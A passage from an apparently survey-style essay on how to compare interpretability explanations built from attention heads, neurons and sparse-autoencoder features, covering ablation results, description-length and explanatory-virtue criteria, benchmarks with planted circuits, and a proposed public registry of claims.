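The last column also needs care, because what counts as a "run" depends on the type of component. For heads and neurons, it is a new search on a fresh sample of prompts. For learned features, it should also include training new SAEs, so the result can vary for more reasons. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that SAEs from different runs can differ in their individual features while the features occupy reproducible subspaces. Matching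 features one by one may therefore understate what the runs have in common.

### The closest real comparison

Li and Subramani come closest to running such a test. Besides the circuits of heads, MLP blocks and neurons described earlier, they used publicly released SAEs to extract circuits of learned features for the same six tasks in Gemma-2-2B. They compared the damage from ablating each circuit with the damage from ablating a random set of the same size and, for heads and MLP blocks, the same mix of types.

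Learned features and neurons gave similar results. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating another task's circuit did, and the difference was 28.3 percent of the original accuracy for learned features and 29.7 percent for neurons. Circuits of heads and MLP blocks showed no such gap. Learned features recurred across a task's examples only slightly more often than neurons did, and were about as necessary for the tasks.

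This is the best direct evidence so far on whether learned features make better circuit nodes than neurons, and it shows almost no advantage for features. Li and Subramani call it preliminary because it covers one model and one family of SAEs. It also measures only what breaks when a circuit is removed, so it does not settle how much of the behaviour each circuit could produce alone.

They matched the circuits by share of the available units. In the main setting, the circuit for a single example contains the top 10 percent. In Gemma-2-2B, this is about 23 heads and MLP blocks, which a reader could study in an afternoon, but more than 22,000 neurons, which are too many for a reader to get through.

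In the main experiments, ablating the neuron circuit for the indirect-object task left accuracy unchanged, although neuron circuits mattered for other tasks. This fits the earlier finding that the model performs the indirect-object task mainly through attention heads.

### Arguments against a single standard

A common ranking may not make sense if the best unit varies by task. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) rejects the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists explain the same organism in terms of molecules, cells or organs, depending on the question. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding in a given context.

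More practically, Hu and colleagues recommend treating the unit of analysis as a hypothesis and checking the neighbouring levels. If a neuron seems to carry out a computation, one can test whether the rest of the population still performs it without that neuron. One can also test whether a few neurons are enough when a pattern across many seems responsible. Because these checks require comparable tests on different units, pluralism does not rule out a joint test, though it is a reason to avoid a single total score.

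The amount of work required is a harder problem, especially for human studies. Suppose people predict a model's behaviour correctly 60 percent of the time without an explanation and 70 percent with one. Detecting this difference with the conventional 80 percent power and 5 percent significance level takes about 350 independent predictions in each group. Comparing three methods and a control group on six tasks would take about 8,400. Language models could make the predictions instead, but they might predict well from explanations that no person can follow.

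The inflated circuit scores in the competition that Arad and colleagues describe suggest that researchers will also optimise whatever a benchmark measures. Capping the scores would stop that strategy but would not help when the worse circuit scores better on faithfulness itself. A separate test on new prompts, like the one Geng and colleagues used, could catch some of these cases. A benchmark could go further and include models with planted circuits that its organisers keep secret.

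### Description length

One way to compare different kinds of explanation is by the length of the message each would need. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde and Pearce, 2024) applies this idea to SAEs. The message describes an activation by listing which dictionary units are active and how strongly. A good SAE allows an accurate reconstruction from a short message.

Counting bits can reverse a judgement based on sparsity. Suppose one SAE has 16,384 units, of which 30 are active, and another has about a million, of which 25 are active. Naming a unit takes 14 bits in the first and 20 in the second. If each unit's strength takes 8 more bits, describing the active units takes 660 bits in the first SAE and 700 in the second, so the second has the longer description even though it is sparser.

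Ayonrinde and Pearce tested the approach on images of handwritten digits. An SAE can memorise whole digits, which gives very sparse descriptions but needs a huge dictionary, or use tiny fragments, which need a small dictionary but many active units. The shortest descriptions came from an intermediate solution whose features were line segments. Ayonrinde and Pearce also require that a reader can understand each feature separately, because a short description is of little use if its parts make sense only in combination.

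The idea is harder to apply to the invented comparison. Picking 20 heads out of 144 takes about 80 bits, picking 100 neurons out of 36,864 takes about 990, and picking 100 learned features takes about 1,290 if there are 24,576 for each MLP block. By this count the heads are the simplest explanation, but identifying a head does not explain what it does. The 20 heads contain about 3.9 million weights, while the 100 neurons contain only about 154,000.

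Explanations that use learned features also require the dictionaries that define those features. These 12 dictionaries would contain about 450 million numbers, while GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters. That is far too many numbers for explaining one behaviour, but the same dictionaries could help explain thousands of behaviours.

According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which presents the weight-decomposition method VPD, SAEs are designed to give short descriptions of the activations, and VPD is designed to give short descriptions of the weights that matter on an input. Researchers ultimately want a short description of the computation. The paper calls VPD's measure a proxy and sees no reason to believe that it is the best one. Until researchers agree on how to measure the length of a computation, description length cannot serve as the common measure of size.

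### Explanatory virtues

*Evaluating Explanations*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, takes a broader approach by collecting properties that philosophers of science consider signs of a true theory, such as accuracy, simplicity, success on new data and the ability to explain many observations together. Simplicity has three versions: the number of entities in the explanation, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These can disagree, as the invented comparison shows.

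One virtue addresses explanations that researchers can adjust to fit anything. An explanation $E$ is "hard to vary" if no small edit improves

$$\log P(\text{data}\mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k$ measures complexity. Suppose a researcher adds a special case to a circuit diagram to cover a few awkward prompts. If it improves the first term by 2 and increases the complexity by 5, the original explanation was better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry that SAEs fail this test. Some active units hardly affect the model's later computation, so their values are almost free parameters, and researchers can always enlarge a dictionary that reconstructs poorly.

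One criticism of circuits is that researchers usually study them one at a time and give no credit for parts that also explain other behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has some advantage here because the same dictionary has to describe every activation at a layer. A joint test should cover many tasks and measure how often explanations reuse the same units, because a test on a single task would miss this advantage and count the entire dictionary against the SAE.

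Ayonrinde and Jaburi define most of the virtues mathematically, but they rate the methods by judgement, using a rubric. The test they favour, compact proofs, could in principle compare a circuit of heads with a circuit of learned features by how short a proof each allows and how strong a guarantee that proof gives. But nobody knows how to get useful guarantees for large models.

### A shared record of claims

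Better scores would not help much if the results remained scattered. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and partial findings, and debate guidelines based on them. Barez co-wrote both this proposal and the five-dimension framework.

The most distinctive part of the proposal is a system that links each claim to the experiments, assumptions and other claims it depends on. Lan and colleagues begin with the dispute over the permutation networks. The system would have warned everyone who relied on the coset account when a later team showed that the interventions behind it were weak evidence. It could also estimate how credible each claim remains, although Lan and colleagues want people to make the final judgement.

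Lan and colleagues cite precedents in other fields, such as the minimum reporting rules for microarray experiments in biology. They expect the objection that standards discourage new ideas, and answer that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. A harder problem is that checking other people's work brings little prestige. Public profiles on the platform that credit reviewers and partial contributors might help, but the platform depends on active users, who have not yet been recruited.

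*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) applies the same questions about causal assumptions to ten papers, including the indirect-object study, ACDC and Anthropic's two early papers on SAEs. This shows, on a small scale, that the same audit can cover work on both circuits and features.

Many of the technical tools for a joint test already exist. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues has fixed tasks, corrupted prompts and a public leaderboard, and trained SAEs are available for several of its models. The methods for extracting circuits of heads, neurons and learned features are public. InterpBench supplies models with planted circuits. Sheng and Fu have set out what a study should report about how it extracted and compared its circuits.

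Nobody has combined these into a benchmark that accepts all three kinds of circuit for the same behaviour and penalises each for everything it leaves running. Such a benchmark would also need models with a known mechanism and enough superposition to test SAEs, and the InterpBench models have too little superposition. Barez and colleagues have not scored any method on their five dimensions, and the registry of claims is still a proposal.
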